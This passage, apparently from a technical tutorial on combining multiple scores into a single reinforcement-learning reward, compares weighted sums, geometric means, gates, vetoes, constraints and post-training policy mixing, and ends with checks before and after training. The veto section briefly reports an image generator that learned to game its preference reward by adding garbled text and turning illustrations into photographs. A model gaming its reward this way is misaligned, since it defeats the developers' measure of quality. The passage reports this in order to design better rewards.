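A less obvious drawback is that the coefficient depends on where a scale starts. The method subtracts the lowest possible score before computing the coefficient, so listing SOTOPIA's financial scale as 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5 would greatly reduce the mean without changing the standard deviation. With GPT-4's average of 0.81, the coefficient would be about seven times as large. Under fixed weights, the same change would only shift every reward by a constant, which GRPO ignores. He et al. acknowledge that the coefficient depends on such shifts,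 and they tested only pairs of dimensions.

Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, move weight towards dimensions that are improving reliably. For each dimension, the program keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, and every four steps it computes

$$Q = (\mu_{\text{new}} - 0.1\,\sigma_{\text{new}}) - (\mu_{\text{old}} - 0.1\,\sigma_{\text{old}}), \qquad w_{\text{new}} \propto w_{\text{old}}\,e^{3Q}$$

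A dimension with $Q = 0.05$ gains about 16% in weight relative to one with $Q = 0$. The program also gives more weight to the kinds of prompt, such as coding or creative writing, on which the currently favoured dimensions vary most.

Zhi and colleagues used a language model to score eight dimensions and compared their method, which changes the dimensions' weights, with a plain average. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.12 across seven benchmarks before training, 48.46 after training with the plain average and 50.03 with changing weights. Qwen3-8B averaged 60.56, 62.17 and 63.69 respectively.

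Most of that gain came from reweighting the prompts. On the five benchmarks used to test the parts separately, the full method beat the plain average by about 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 for Qwen3-8B. Changing only the dimension weights accounted for 0.6 and 0.4 points of this. The full method's lead shrank to about 0.2 points on a 32B model.

The coefficient of variation gives a high weight to a check that the model rarely passes, but *SPARD* does not increase that check's weight until its scores start to rise. Under *SPARD*, a dimension that is getting worse has a negative $Q$ and loses weight. If a model began to leak secrets as its other scores improved, *SPARD* would reduce the penalty for leaking just as the problem appeared, so a developer would need to keep the weight on secrecy fixed.

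### Which words get the credit

All these methods give every token of a response the same advantage. If a database query is correctly formatted but selects the wrong column, the credit for its format also reinforces that choice of column. Zhai and colleagues keep decoupled normalisation but direct half of each dimension's advantage to the relevant tokens. To find these tokens, the program runs the model over its own response twice, with and without the information behind that score, such as the correct query or an error message. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs get the largest share.

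Average accuracy on database queries rose from 67.32% to 68.60% for the 3B model and from 71.55% to 73.15% for the 7B model. When the researchers shuffled the shares of credit among the tokens of each 7B response, accuracy fell to 71.03%, so the gain depends on the right tokens getting the credit. The extra runs made each training step 10% to 20% longer. The method needs information that can be written as text, which rules out a length limit. The researchers haven't tested it on scores from a language-model judge.

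## Other ways to combine the scores

With fixed weights, losing a point on secrecy lowers the reward by the same amount whether the agent has dropped one hint or has already given away nearly everything. A developer may want the penalty for each lost point to grow as a score gets worse, or may want some failures to count so heavily that high scores elsewhere can't make up for them. Several rules do this, but they rank different responses highest.

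Suppose three conversations have rescaled scores for goal, relationship and secrecy. The balanced one scores 0.6 on each. In the lopsided one (0.9, 0.2, 0.8), the agent achieves nearly all of its goal but badly damages the relationship. In the leaky one (1, 1, 0), the agent fully achieves its goal and greatly improves the relationship, but reveals every secret.

| Rule | Reward | Balanced | Lopsided | Leaky |
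|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\frac{1}{3}(z_1+z_2+z_3)$ | 0.60 | 0.63 | **0.67** |
| Geometric mean | $(z_1 z_2 z_3)^{1/3}$ | **0.60** | 0.52 | 0 |
| Minimum | $\min(z_1,z_2,z_3)$ | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ideal point, fixed ends | $D^-/(D^+ + D^-)$ | **0.600** | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Ideal point, observed ends | the same, with ends from the group | **0.59** | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Gate | average, but 0 if secrecy is below 0.5 | 0.60 | **0.63** | 0 |
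| Veto | average, with goal capped at the group mean if secrecy is below 0.5 | 0.60 | **0.63** | 0.61 |
| Constraint, $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\frac{1}{2}(z_1+z_2)+\lambda(z_3-0.5)$ | 0.62 | 0.61 | **0.90** |
| Constraint, $\lambda = 1$ | the same | 0.70 | **0.85** | 0.50 |
| Lexicographic, secrecy first | an order, not a number | 2nd | **1st** | 3rd |
| Pareto set | no choice yet | kept | kept | kept |

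### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the $K$-th root, where $K$ is the number of dimensions. With weights that add up to 1, it becomes $\prod_j z_j^{w_j}$. A given percentage change in a score changes the result by the same percentage, whatever the score's starting value. Dropping from 0.9 to 0.8 is a loss of 11%, while dropping from 0.2 to 0.1 is a loss of 50%, so the model gains most by improving its worst scores. The geometric mean suits cases where every dimension is necessary but the developer still accepts some trade-offs between them.

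To make up for a small loss on dimension $k$, a response needs, for each raw point lost,

$$\frac{w_k/(s_k-a_k)}{w_j/(s_j-a_j)}$$

points on dimension $j$. In the matching formula for a sum, the widths $W_k$ and $W_j$ stood where the distances from the minimum now stand. In a product, the widths only multiply every reward by the same constant, which GRPO cancels. The origins, which were harmless in a sum, now set the exchange rates.

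The disagreement over SOTOPIA's financial scale shows how much this matters. Response A scores 9 for goal and 1 for financial benefit, and response B scores 6 for goal and 3 for financial benefit.

| Financial scale | Sum for A and B | Product for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | **1.5**, 1.4 | **0.54**, 0.48 |
| 0 to 10 | **1.0**, 0.9 | 0.09, **0.18** |

A developer who multiplies the scores therefore has to check what zero means on each scale. For secrecy, it means the agent leaked everything critical, which could reasonably cancel all other success. For knowledge, it means the agent learned nothing new, so even a flawless conversation with nothing to learn would earn a reward of 0.

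Programs often avoid zeros by setting a floor, but the floor then determines the penalty. With a secrecy floor of 0.01, the leaky conversation earns 0.22. Raising the floor to 0.2 increases that to 0.58, which is more than the lopsided conversation earns.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a related rule for reward models, which adds up $\log \sigma(r_j - c_j)$, where $r_j$ is the score on property $j$ and $c_j$ is a reference score. If $\sigma(r_j - c_j)$ is the probability that a response is good enough on property $j$, and the properties are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the response is good enough on all of them. The sum is the logarithm of that product. Raising a score that is already well above its reference adds almost nothing to the sum.

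*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares a summed reward with a multiplied one. The science figures are averages over two benchmarks of correct format, correct answers and both together.

| Task and model | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | **44.4** |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | **63.2** | 54.3 |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-3B | **68.7** | 67.6 |
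| Tool calls in the right format, Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4 | **88.2** |
| Correct tool calls, strict scoring | 27.8 | **33.7** |
| Correct tool calls, the benchmark's own scoring | **51.3** | 51.0 |

Neither rule wins consistently. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the two were within 0.01 points of each other.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known example of the geometric mean is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used since 1990 to rank countries by health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe a min-max normalisation with fixed end points. These are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and $100 and $75,000 for income per head, which is put on a logarithmic scale. The notes call the minimums "natural zeros" and give a reason for each. For life expectancy, the reason is that no country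 in the 20th century had a figure below 20 years.

Benin's 2023 scores in the Human Development Index are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, slightly below the plain average of 0.525. The education score is a plain average of two others, one for the schooling adults have had and one for the schooling children can expect, so a high score on one can fully offset a low score on the other. UNDP accepts this because many countries with poorly schooled adults are trying hard to get every child into school.

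Until 2010, the whole Human Development Index (HDI) was a plain average. Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces it, explained the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued, for example, that a country should put more emphasis on health after an HIV epidemic than it did before. An average doesn't allow for this, because an extra year of life adds the same amount at any level of health.

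In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how the index traded off income against life expectancy after it switched to the geometric mean. In Zimbabwe, an extra $0.52 of annual income per person would outweigh the loss of a year of life expectancy. In the richest countries, it would take about $9,000. The highest amount was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. The switch had lowered the value the index placed on a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

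The cause is the zero on the income scale. With today's end points, income $y$ and life expectancy $L$, the extra income that offsets one lost year is roughly

$$\text{geometric: } \frac{y\,(\ln y-\ln 100)}{L-20} \qquad\qquad \text{average: } \frac{y\,(\ln 75{,}000-\ln 100)}{85-20}$$

In Benin, with an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8, an extra year of life is worth about $340 of income under the geometric mean and $388 under the average. In an imaginary country with the same life expectancy and an income of $110, it is worth $0.26 under the geometric mean and $11.20 under the average. As income approaches the minimum, its score approaches zero, so a few cents raise that score by a large percentage.

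Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, not the value of their lives, and that a little extra income expands capabilities enormously in a very poor country. He also pointed out that the new formula barely changed the overall results, since Sub-Saharan Africa's average fell only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, objected that Rodríguez couldn't dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant while criticising the old index for having constant trade-offs.

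According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, the family of indices Ravallion favoured has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but gives less sensible rankings. Trade-offs, which were Ravallion's concern, matter more for a training reward. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises the reward most easily, so an odd trade-off near the bottom of a scale affects the model's behaviour even if it hardly changes the ranking of current responses.

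### The minimum

If the reward is the lowest score, a high score on one dimension cannot make up for a low score on another. This makes sense when the same score means the same quality on every dimension, as when one judge scores translations into ten languages and the developer cares about the worst translation.

SOTOPIA's scales don't meet that condition. After rescaling, GPT-4's average scores were 0.37 for knowledge and at least 0.58 for everything else, so the minimum would usually be the knowledge score. The antique-chair seller who let slip that he needed cash scored 0.4 for knowledge and 0.7 for secrecy. He could have leaked more secrets, lowering his secrecy score to 0.4, without changing his reward.

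Taking the minimum also gives no credit for improving any score except the lowest, so (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 1, 1) tie. A rule called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores and, if those are equal too, the third-lowest.

Another problem is that the lowest score is often low because of judge error. If seven dimensions are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest score is on average 1.35 points too low. Its standard deviation is also about two thirds larger than that of the mean.

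### Distance from an ideal profile

Another approach treats each response as a point whose coordinates are its scores. The reward is $D^-/(D^+ + D^-)$, where $D^+$ is the distance to the point with perfect scores and $D^-$ is the distance to the point with the worst scores.

With fixed ends of all ones and all zeros, a response whose scores are all equal earns exactly their average. Uneven scores pull the reward away from the average and towards 0.5. This favours balance among good responses, since (0.8, 0.8) earns 0.80 and (1, 0.6) earns 0.74, but it favours imbalance among poor ones, where (0.2, 0.2) earns 0.20 and (0.4, 0) earns 0.26. The penalty for a zero is also mild. In the comparison table, the leaky conversation comes last with fixed ends, but only 0.014 behind the balanced one.

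*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rubrics. For each prompt, a judge compares every pair of eight responses on each criterion. A response's score on a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting half. The method then weights each criterion by combining its preset importance with how well it separates the responses and how little it overlaps with other criteria. After rescaling and weighting the scores, it takes the group's best and worst values on each criterion as the two ideals.

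In one group, a weighted average scored one response 0.670 and another 0.623, but the distance rule with the same weights reversed their order, scoring them 0.607 and 0.669. When the two methods disagree, the distance rule does not always favour the more balanced response. The paper's worked example compares eight love poems on four criteria. The seventh poem won 43%, 36%, 43% and 36% of its comparisons, and the first won 29%, 64%, 14% and 36%. The weighted average puts the seventh poem slightly ahead, 0.39 to 0.38, but the distance rule puts the less balanced first poem ahead, 0.42 to 0.36.

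Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on several versions of the reward and averaged the results on four benchmarks of open-ended answers.

| Reward | Benchmark average | Judge calls per group |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, observed ends | 63.02 | 112 |
| Distance, fixed ends | 60.81 | 112 |
| Weighted average of the same win rates | 59.83 | 112 |
| Distance, all criteria judged in one call per pair | 62.23 | 28 |
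| One overall preference per pair | 61.79 | 28 |
| One overall score per response | 54.77 | 8 |

With the same comparisons and weights, the distance rule beat the average by 3.2 points, but its lead fell to 1.0 point when the ends of the scale were fixed. Comparing responses in pairs seems to matter more than either. Asking for a single overall preference, with no formula for combining criteria, did better than averaging the separate win rates.

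The full method used 2.00 billion judge tokens, against 0.07 billion for methods that score each response once. Judging all criteria in one call reduced this to 0.52 billion but lowered performance by 0.8 points. The same model served as judge in training and on the benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect that model's biases. Using the lowest and highest observed scores as the ends of the scale also brings back the problem that adding a response can change the order of two others.

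### Gates

A gate sets the reward to zero unless a critical score reaches a threshold $t$:

$$r = \begin{cases} f(z) & \text{if } z_c \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_c$ is the critical score and $f$ is any rule for combining the scores, such as an average. A gate suits a requirement that must be met for the other scores to matter. The conditioned length reward is a gate on a single term, since a short answer gets its bonus only if it is correct.

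Hugging Face's *Rubrics* documents ready-made components for combining scores in OpenEnv, a toolkit for building training environments. `WeightedSum` computes a weighted average. `Gate` returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. `Sequential` runs checks in order and, if one returns 0, returns 0 without running the rest.

In the documentation's main example, a program's reward is 0 unless it compiles and passes at least half its tests. If it does, its reward is 0.7 times the share of tests passed plus 0.3 times a style score. A program that compiles and has perfect style gets 0 if it passes 49% of its tests and 0.65 if it passes 50%.

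If a gate is a term in a weighted sum, good scores on other terms can offset a failure. Another example from Hugging Face includes the compilation gate in the sum with a weight of 0.2. A program that fails to compile and passes no tests can still earn 0.3 for style.

The main drawback of a hard gate is that training can stall. If every response in a group fails, the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO, even if some responses came much closer to passing than others. This is common when a response must meet every item of a long rubric. If a model meets each of 18 criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all of them 1.8% of the time, and every response in a group of six fails on about 90% of prompts.

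*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving partial credit and a bonus for perfection. In one version, a response earns up to 15 points in proportion to the criteria it meets, loses up to 4.5 for things it should have avoided, and gets 5 more if it makes no mistakes. If 18 criteria carry equal points, meeting 17 earns 14.2 and meeting all 18 earns 20. The last criterion met adds seven times as much as any other, but a response that misses one criterion still scores higher than a response that misses five.

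Accuracy on 500 heart-related questions was 36.2% before training, 39.6% after training on a weighted sum and 49.8% with the perfection bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't train on a pass/fail reward, so the result doesn't measure the drawbacks of a hard gate.

Their other version reached 50.2%. It has no perfection bonus, but it multiplies the reward by a factor that grows with the number of criteria. They say this gives harder prompts more influence on training. GRPO should cancel that factor, because every response to a prompt has the same rubric, so the improvement must come from something else, such as the slightly curved scale or the treatment of penalties.

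### Vetoes

A veto removes only the reward that a response gained by cheating. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on three equally weighted scores: predicted human preference, faithfulness to the prompt, and avoidance of unrequested content. They found that the model had learned two tricks, adding garbled text and turning requested illustrations into photographs, and then added detectors for both.

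With $z$ as an image's z-score for preference and $v$ equal to 1 if a relevant detector fires, the new preference score is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image that the detectors flag for cheating loses any above-average preference score. Passing the detectors earns no reward, so they don't become a target themselves. A language model decides beforehand which checks apply to each prompt, so a photographic look counts against an image only if the user wanted something else.

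The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's, for two preference rewards. A score of 0.5 means no improvement.

| Comparison | Arena reward | PickScore reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors as an extra term in the sum | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Unrequested content penalised on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 |
| Penalised only where the prompt is strict | 0.642 | 0.581 |

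The veto was far better than the extra term, although Ban and colleagues tried the extra term only with a weight of 1 and ran each experiment once. The veto was no better than using no detectors, which gave win rates of 0.642 and 0.581. But the two models failed on different prompts, and averaging the parameter changes from both runs raised the win rates to 0.660 and 0.626. In blind votes by users of the Arena website, the averaged model scored 1,202 and the original scored 1,133.

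A veto does not protect well against serious harm. If an image already has a below-average preference score, a violation adds no penalty. The leaky conversation in the first table still gets 0.61, more than the balanced one. Vetoes suit violations that matter because they inflate another score, whereas a leak is harmful even in a conversation that goes badly.

### Constraints with a learned penalty

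Sometimes a developer knows what level of a score is acceptable but not how to weight it. A constraint states the level directly, for example that average secrecy must be at least $d$. The training program then adjusts the weight $\lambda$ on secrecy until the model complies:

$$r = f(z) + \lambda\,(z_c - d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - \text{average of } z_c)\big)$$

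Here, $f$ combines the other dimensions and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows while the model falls short and shrinks once it does better than required.

In the comparison table, the leaky conversation ranks first until $\lambda$ passes 0.56. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.1, the target is 0.5 and every secret currently leaks, $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 per step, so training would encourage leaking for the first dozen steps. The penalty would then keep growing until the average reached the target, probably overshoot, and fall again.

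The constraint applies to an average, so an average secrecy of 0.95 allows 5% of conversations to leak everything. A developer worried about complete leaks should constrain how often they happen.

This method comes from the theory of constrained decision problems in operations research and control. In the 2010s, researchers applied it to reinforcement learning, mostly with simulated robots. *Safe RLHF* (2023) brought it to language models by training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximising helpfulness with a limit on average harm. Liang and colleagues describe constrained training as often unstable. The 2026 experiments with gates and vetoes use fixed thresholds instead, which is simpler but gives up automatic adjustment.

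### Strict priorities

A lexicographic order ranks responses by their score on the most important dimension, however small the difference, and uses the next dimension only to break ties. With secrecy first, the lopsided conversation beats the balanced one by 0.8 to 0.6, even though it ruined the relationship.

GRPO needs a single number as the reward, and very unequal weights can encode a strict priority order among the dimensions in one. For seven whole-number scores from 0 to 10, each weight must be 11 times the next, which makes the first 1,771,561 times the last. When responses differ on the first dimension, the others have almost no influence on the advantages. When all responses tie on it, GRPO divides by the small remaining spread, so the next dimension largely determines the advantages.

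This works best when a reliable program checks the first dimension and ties are common. *What Broke & Why* preferred a reward of this form, which counted secondary scores only behind correctness, to decoupled normalisation. With a language-model judge, a one-point error on secrecy would override any real difference on the other six dimensions. Grouping the scores into a few wide bands reduces the problem, though an error near the edge of a band can still move a score into the wrong one.

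### Separate models and a later choice

A developer can also postpone the trade-off until after training. Liang and colleagues train a separate "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. They call the method PRISM. All the policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix. At each token, the program combines their logits, the numbers that determine the probabilities of possible next tokens:

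$$\ell = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\ell_k^{+} - \gamma\,\ell^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Changing the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ does not require retraining. In one test with three positive policies, the researchers gave each policy in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each policy's own measure was highest in the setting where that policy had the larger weight.

The method still needs exchange rates between the rewards, despite the paper's title. In theory, each positive policy multiplies the original model's probabilities by $e^{\eta R_k}$, where $R_k$ is its reward. Combining the policies with weights $\alpha_k$ multiplies these factors, giving $e^{\eta \sum_k \alpha_k R_k}$ and a correction from the negative policy. The result is the policy that training on a weighted sum would aim for, with an added penalty for failing on any one reward. In practice, unlike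 training on a weighted sum, the method gives each reward its own training signal and lets the developer set the weights afterwards.

On the science questions, Liang and colleagues report that PRISM beat the best of three alternatives (the summed reward, the multiplied reward and decoupled normalisation) by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points on the three models. The 8.0 figure depends on an arithmetic error. They give 58.45 as the average score for one benchmark, but its component scores of 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67 average 47.6. Correcting this reduces the lead to 2.6 points. On tool calls, PRISM beat decoupled normalisation by 1.4 points on format and 1.3 on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, but trailed it by 0.2 on the stricter accuracy measure.

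The extra computation continues after training, because every token needs a calculation for each policy. Seven dimensions would need eight calculations per token. The program can run these in parallel, so responses need not be much slower, but memory use and computation still grow with the number of policies.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained models avoids that problem. Researchers proposed this in 2023 as a way to choose the weights on different rewards after training, and Ban and colleagues' averaged image model is a recent, related example. The developer has to train several models but ends up with a single model of ordinary size. The averaged model may not behave like a compromise between the originals, so each mixture needs its own test.

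The simplest way to postpone the decision is to train several models with different rewards, keep the Pareto-optimal ones and choose among them. Of the nine models from *Sotopia-RL* whose scores appeared earlier, only two are Pareto-optimal for goal and secrecy: the one trained on relationship alone and the one trained on three equally weighted dimensions. The developer can then decide whether the second model's extra 0.24 goal points justify a secrecy score 0.58 points lower.

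The Pareto-optimal set becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. When all seven dimensions are compared, seven of the nine models are Pareto-optimal, some only because they lead by a few hundredths of a point.

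## Checking a combined reward before and after training

Before training, a developer can find many of the faults described so far by scoring a sample of the untrained model's responses and doing some arithmetic on the scores. Suppose a customer-support chatbot gives six responses to a question about a missing parcel. A judge scores how far each response solves the problem (resolution, 0 to 10), how polite it is (1 to 5) and how well it protects other people's details (privacy, −10 to 0). A program counts the words, and the developer rescales the count so that 100 words score 1 for brevity and 300 words score 0. The reward is the plain average of the four rescaled scores.

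| Response | Resolution | Politeness | Privacy | Words | Rescaled scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 0 | 240 | 0.9, 0.75, 1, 0.3 | 0.738 |
| B | 10 | 5 | −6 | 160 | 1, 1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.775 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 0 | 220 | 0.7, 0.75, 1, 0.4 | 0.713 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 0 | 120 | 0.3, 1, 1, 0.9 | **0.800** |
| E | 8 | 5 | 0 | 280 | 0.8, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.725 |
| F | 4 | 4 | −1 | 180 | 0.4, 0.75, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.663 |

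Response D gets the highest reward, although it politely dismisses the customer. B comes second, although it gives the customer a neighbour's phone number. With six responses, anyone can spot these problems by reading them. A real pilot needs several hundred responses, with several for each prompt as in GRPO, and at that scale the developer has to rely on the checks below.

### Plots and exchange rates

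The first step is to plot the scores on each dimension. A plot shows reversed scales, extreme values and scores that bunch together. Here the politeness scores are all 4 or 5. If a deliberately rude response also gets a 4, the judge needs better instructions or a replacement. A plot can't show whether the individual scores are right, or how much a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another.

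To check the trade-offs, the developer tabulates the exchange rates, preferably in a unit everyone understands. The table gives the number of words a response would have to cut to offset losing one point. The last column uses swing weights of 100 for privacy, 60 for resolution and 20 each for politeness and brevity, which become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 when divided by their sum.

| Loss of one point | Equal weights | Swing weights |
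|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 20 words | 60 words |
| Politeness | 50 words | 50 words |
| Privacy | 20 words | 100 words |

With equal weights, cutting 120 words makes up for B's six-point leak. The developer should ask whoever is responsible for the chatbot's behaviour, such as the head of customer support, whether they would accept that trade. They would presumably refuse. With the swing weights, the same leak lowers the reward as much as 600 extra words would. That is three times the width of the length scale, so cutting words alone can't offset it.

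If the reward is a geometric mean, the exchange rates change with the scores, so the table needs one column for a typical response and another for a bad one.

### What a response keeps after failing

Another check that needs only the weights is failure score retention, a measure from Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. It is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If all the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1, it is

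$$\text{failure score retention} = 1 - \min_{i \,\in\, \text{core}} w_i$$

With seven equally weighted yes/no criteria, an answer that fails only one core criterion still scores 6/7, or about 86%. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric for a memo about whether to freeze a project gives 5 points each for the file name, one reported figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%. The paper's better version gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the figure and 1 for the file name, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can score at most 4 out of 9, or 44%.

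Aich and colleagues examined 60 rubrics written by human experts for office and computer-terminal tasks. Average retention was 95%, although core criteria held only 83.5% of the total weight. Retention was high partly because the rubrics were long. A rubric with 20 equal core criteria has a retention of 95% however carefully its writers chose them. More worryingly, 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights could be checked were weighted backwards, with more points on the less essential criteria. However, the essential criteria were identified by a language model playing a panel of five experts, so some of these disagreements may be the model's mistakes.

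You can't find this fault by reading the criteria. When the researchers moved weight from core to minor criteria but kept the wording the same, 16 of their 17 other quality measures did not change.

For the chatbot, a response that solves nothing but is otherwise perfect keeps 75% of the reward with equal weights and 70% with the swing weights. An otherwise perfect response with a complete leak keeps 75% with equal weights and 50% with the swing weights, so the swing weights help much more with leaks than with useless answers. If 70% is too much for a useless answer, the developer can raise the weight on resolution or put a gate on it. The paper's measure doesn't cover gates or penalties, so a developer who uses them has to compute the reward of a failing response directly.

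### Effective weights and correlations

The next step uses the pilot scores to compute effective weights, meaning each dimension's share of the reward's variance.

| Dimension | Standard deviation | Equal weights | Swing weights | Swing weights, without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 0.25 | 16% | 14% | 99% |
| Politeness | 0.13 | 50% | −4% | 2% |
| Privacy | 0.22 | **−35%** | 114% | 28% |
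| Brevity | 0.26 | 69% | −24% | −30% |

With equal weights, privacy has a negative effective weight. Under Lu and Jiang's covariance rule, a small training step on these responses would therefore make privacy worse, even though its weight in the formula is positive. Politeness varies least but accounts for half the variance of the combined reward, because differences on the other three dimensions largely cancel out.

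With the swing weights, privacy dominates because of the leak in B. When B is left out, resolution accounts for nearly everything. The developer probably wants this, since the comparison then depends on leaks when they occur and on helpfulness otherwise. Brevity has a negative effective weight in both cases, so answers would probably get longer, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

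Resolution and brevity correlate at −0.52 because more helpful answers tend to be longer, which helps to explain these figures. If that is the main problem, the developer can give credit for brevity only to answers that score at least 5 for resolution. With equal weights, this moves D from first place to fifth but puts B first, so the developer still has to fix the leak separately.

When two criteria have a high positive correlation, Aich and colleagues suggest asking whether removing one would change what the rubric evaluates. If it would only change how points are allocated, the criterion is redundant.

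Small samples make correlations unreliable. For example, resolution and privacy correlate at −0.48 across the six responses but at +0.48 when B is left out. A pilot without any leaks would give privacy an effective weight of zero, but that would not show how the reward would treat a leak.

### Changing the recipe and counting reversals

The last check before training is to start from the plain average with declared ranges, change one choice at a time, and count how many of the 15 pairs of responses change order.

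| Change | Highest reward | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | D | 0 |
| Observed ranges | D | 1 |
| z-scores | D | 1 |
| Resolution weight doubled | B | 4 |
| Politeness weight doubled | D | 1 |
| Privacy weight doubled | D | 4 |
| Brevity weight doubled | D | 2, and 3 tied |
| Brevity left out | E | 8 |
| Swing weights | A | 7 |
| Geometric mean | B | 4 |

Someone should then read the pairs that reverse and judge which response in each is better. A is clearly better than both B and D, but only two of the changes, using swing weights and leaving out brevity, rank it above both. Doubling the weight on privacy still ranks D first, and doubling the weight on resolution favours the response with the leak.

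This is a small version of the sensitivity analysis that statisticians use on composite indicators, such as indices that rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) applies it to the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, such as patents and schooling. A program recalculates the index many times, each time choosing at random how to normalise, how to combine the indicators, whether to leave one out, how to obtain the weights and which of 20 experts supplies them. It then records the average number of places that countries have moved from their published ranks.

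The average shift across 23 countries was almost three places, and as large as nine in some recalculations. Even with equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th with a plain average and 16th with a geometric mean.

To find out which choice matters most, the analysis computes for each choice $X_i$

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the average shift in rank. This is the share of the variance that the choice explains by itself. A second measure, the total effect, also includes its interactions with the other choices, so total effects can add up to more than 1. The last column comes from a second analysis, which covered 72 countries and always used a weighted average.

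| Choice | Share alone | Total effect | Total effect, always averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.214 |
| Rule for combining | 0.245 | 0.425 | fixed |
| Method of weighting | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.623 |
| Choice of expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.592 |

So the developer of a similar index should spend little time choosing between min-max normalisation and z-scores, and much more on the weights and the rule. The choice of normalisation may matter more for training rewards, since a single 5,000-word response can distort an observed range. The table above changes one choice at a time, so it can't show the interactions between choices. With more than a handful of responses, a program can easily vary all the choices at once.

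A more recent audit had reassuring results. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, recalculated the ranks of 139 economies 5,000 times, varying the weights, the treatment of missing data and the rule for combining scores. The middle 90% of the simulated ranks spanned fewer than 10 places for 85 economies and more than 20 for seven. The normalisation and the list of indicators stayed fixed, so these ranges probably understate the uncertainty.

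The audit also found that one indicator, which measures how young the population is, correlates at −0.76 with the index it belongs to. The auditors suggest reporting it as context instead of counting it in the index. A developer shouldn't automatically remove a dimension such as privacy from the reward for the same reason, because training may worsen performance on whatever the reward leaves out.

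Comparisons between large groups are usually safer than comparisons between individuals. Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011), in *Rickety numbers*, tested two world university rankings and found that conclusions about single universities and countries were unsound, while conclusions about whole regions were more robust. GRPO compares individual responses, so a reward that ranks models reliably may still be unreliable in training.

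A stable ranking can still be wrong. If a judge consistently overrates brush-offs, every version of the formula uses the same inflated scores, and the reversal count won't reveal the error.

### What to log and report

During training, the program should log the average score on every dimension, including those outside the reward, in its original units next to the untrained model's average. Dimensions outside the reward matter because leaks increased in *Sotopia-RL*'s main run, where the reward did not include secrecy. Scoring them takes little extra compute if one judge call covers the whole rubric.

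Averages can hide rare failures, so the developer should also set a minimum acceptable score for each dimension before training and report the share of responses below it. For the chatbot, the minimums might be 5 for resolution, 3 for politeness and −5 for privacy, with a maximum length of 300 words.

| Dimension | Average | Responses beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 6.8 | D and F (33%) |
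| Politeness | 4.5 | None |
| Privacy | −1.2 | B (17%) |
| Length | 200 words | None |

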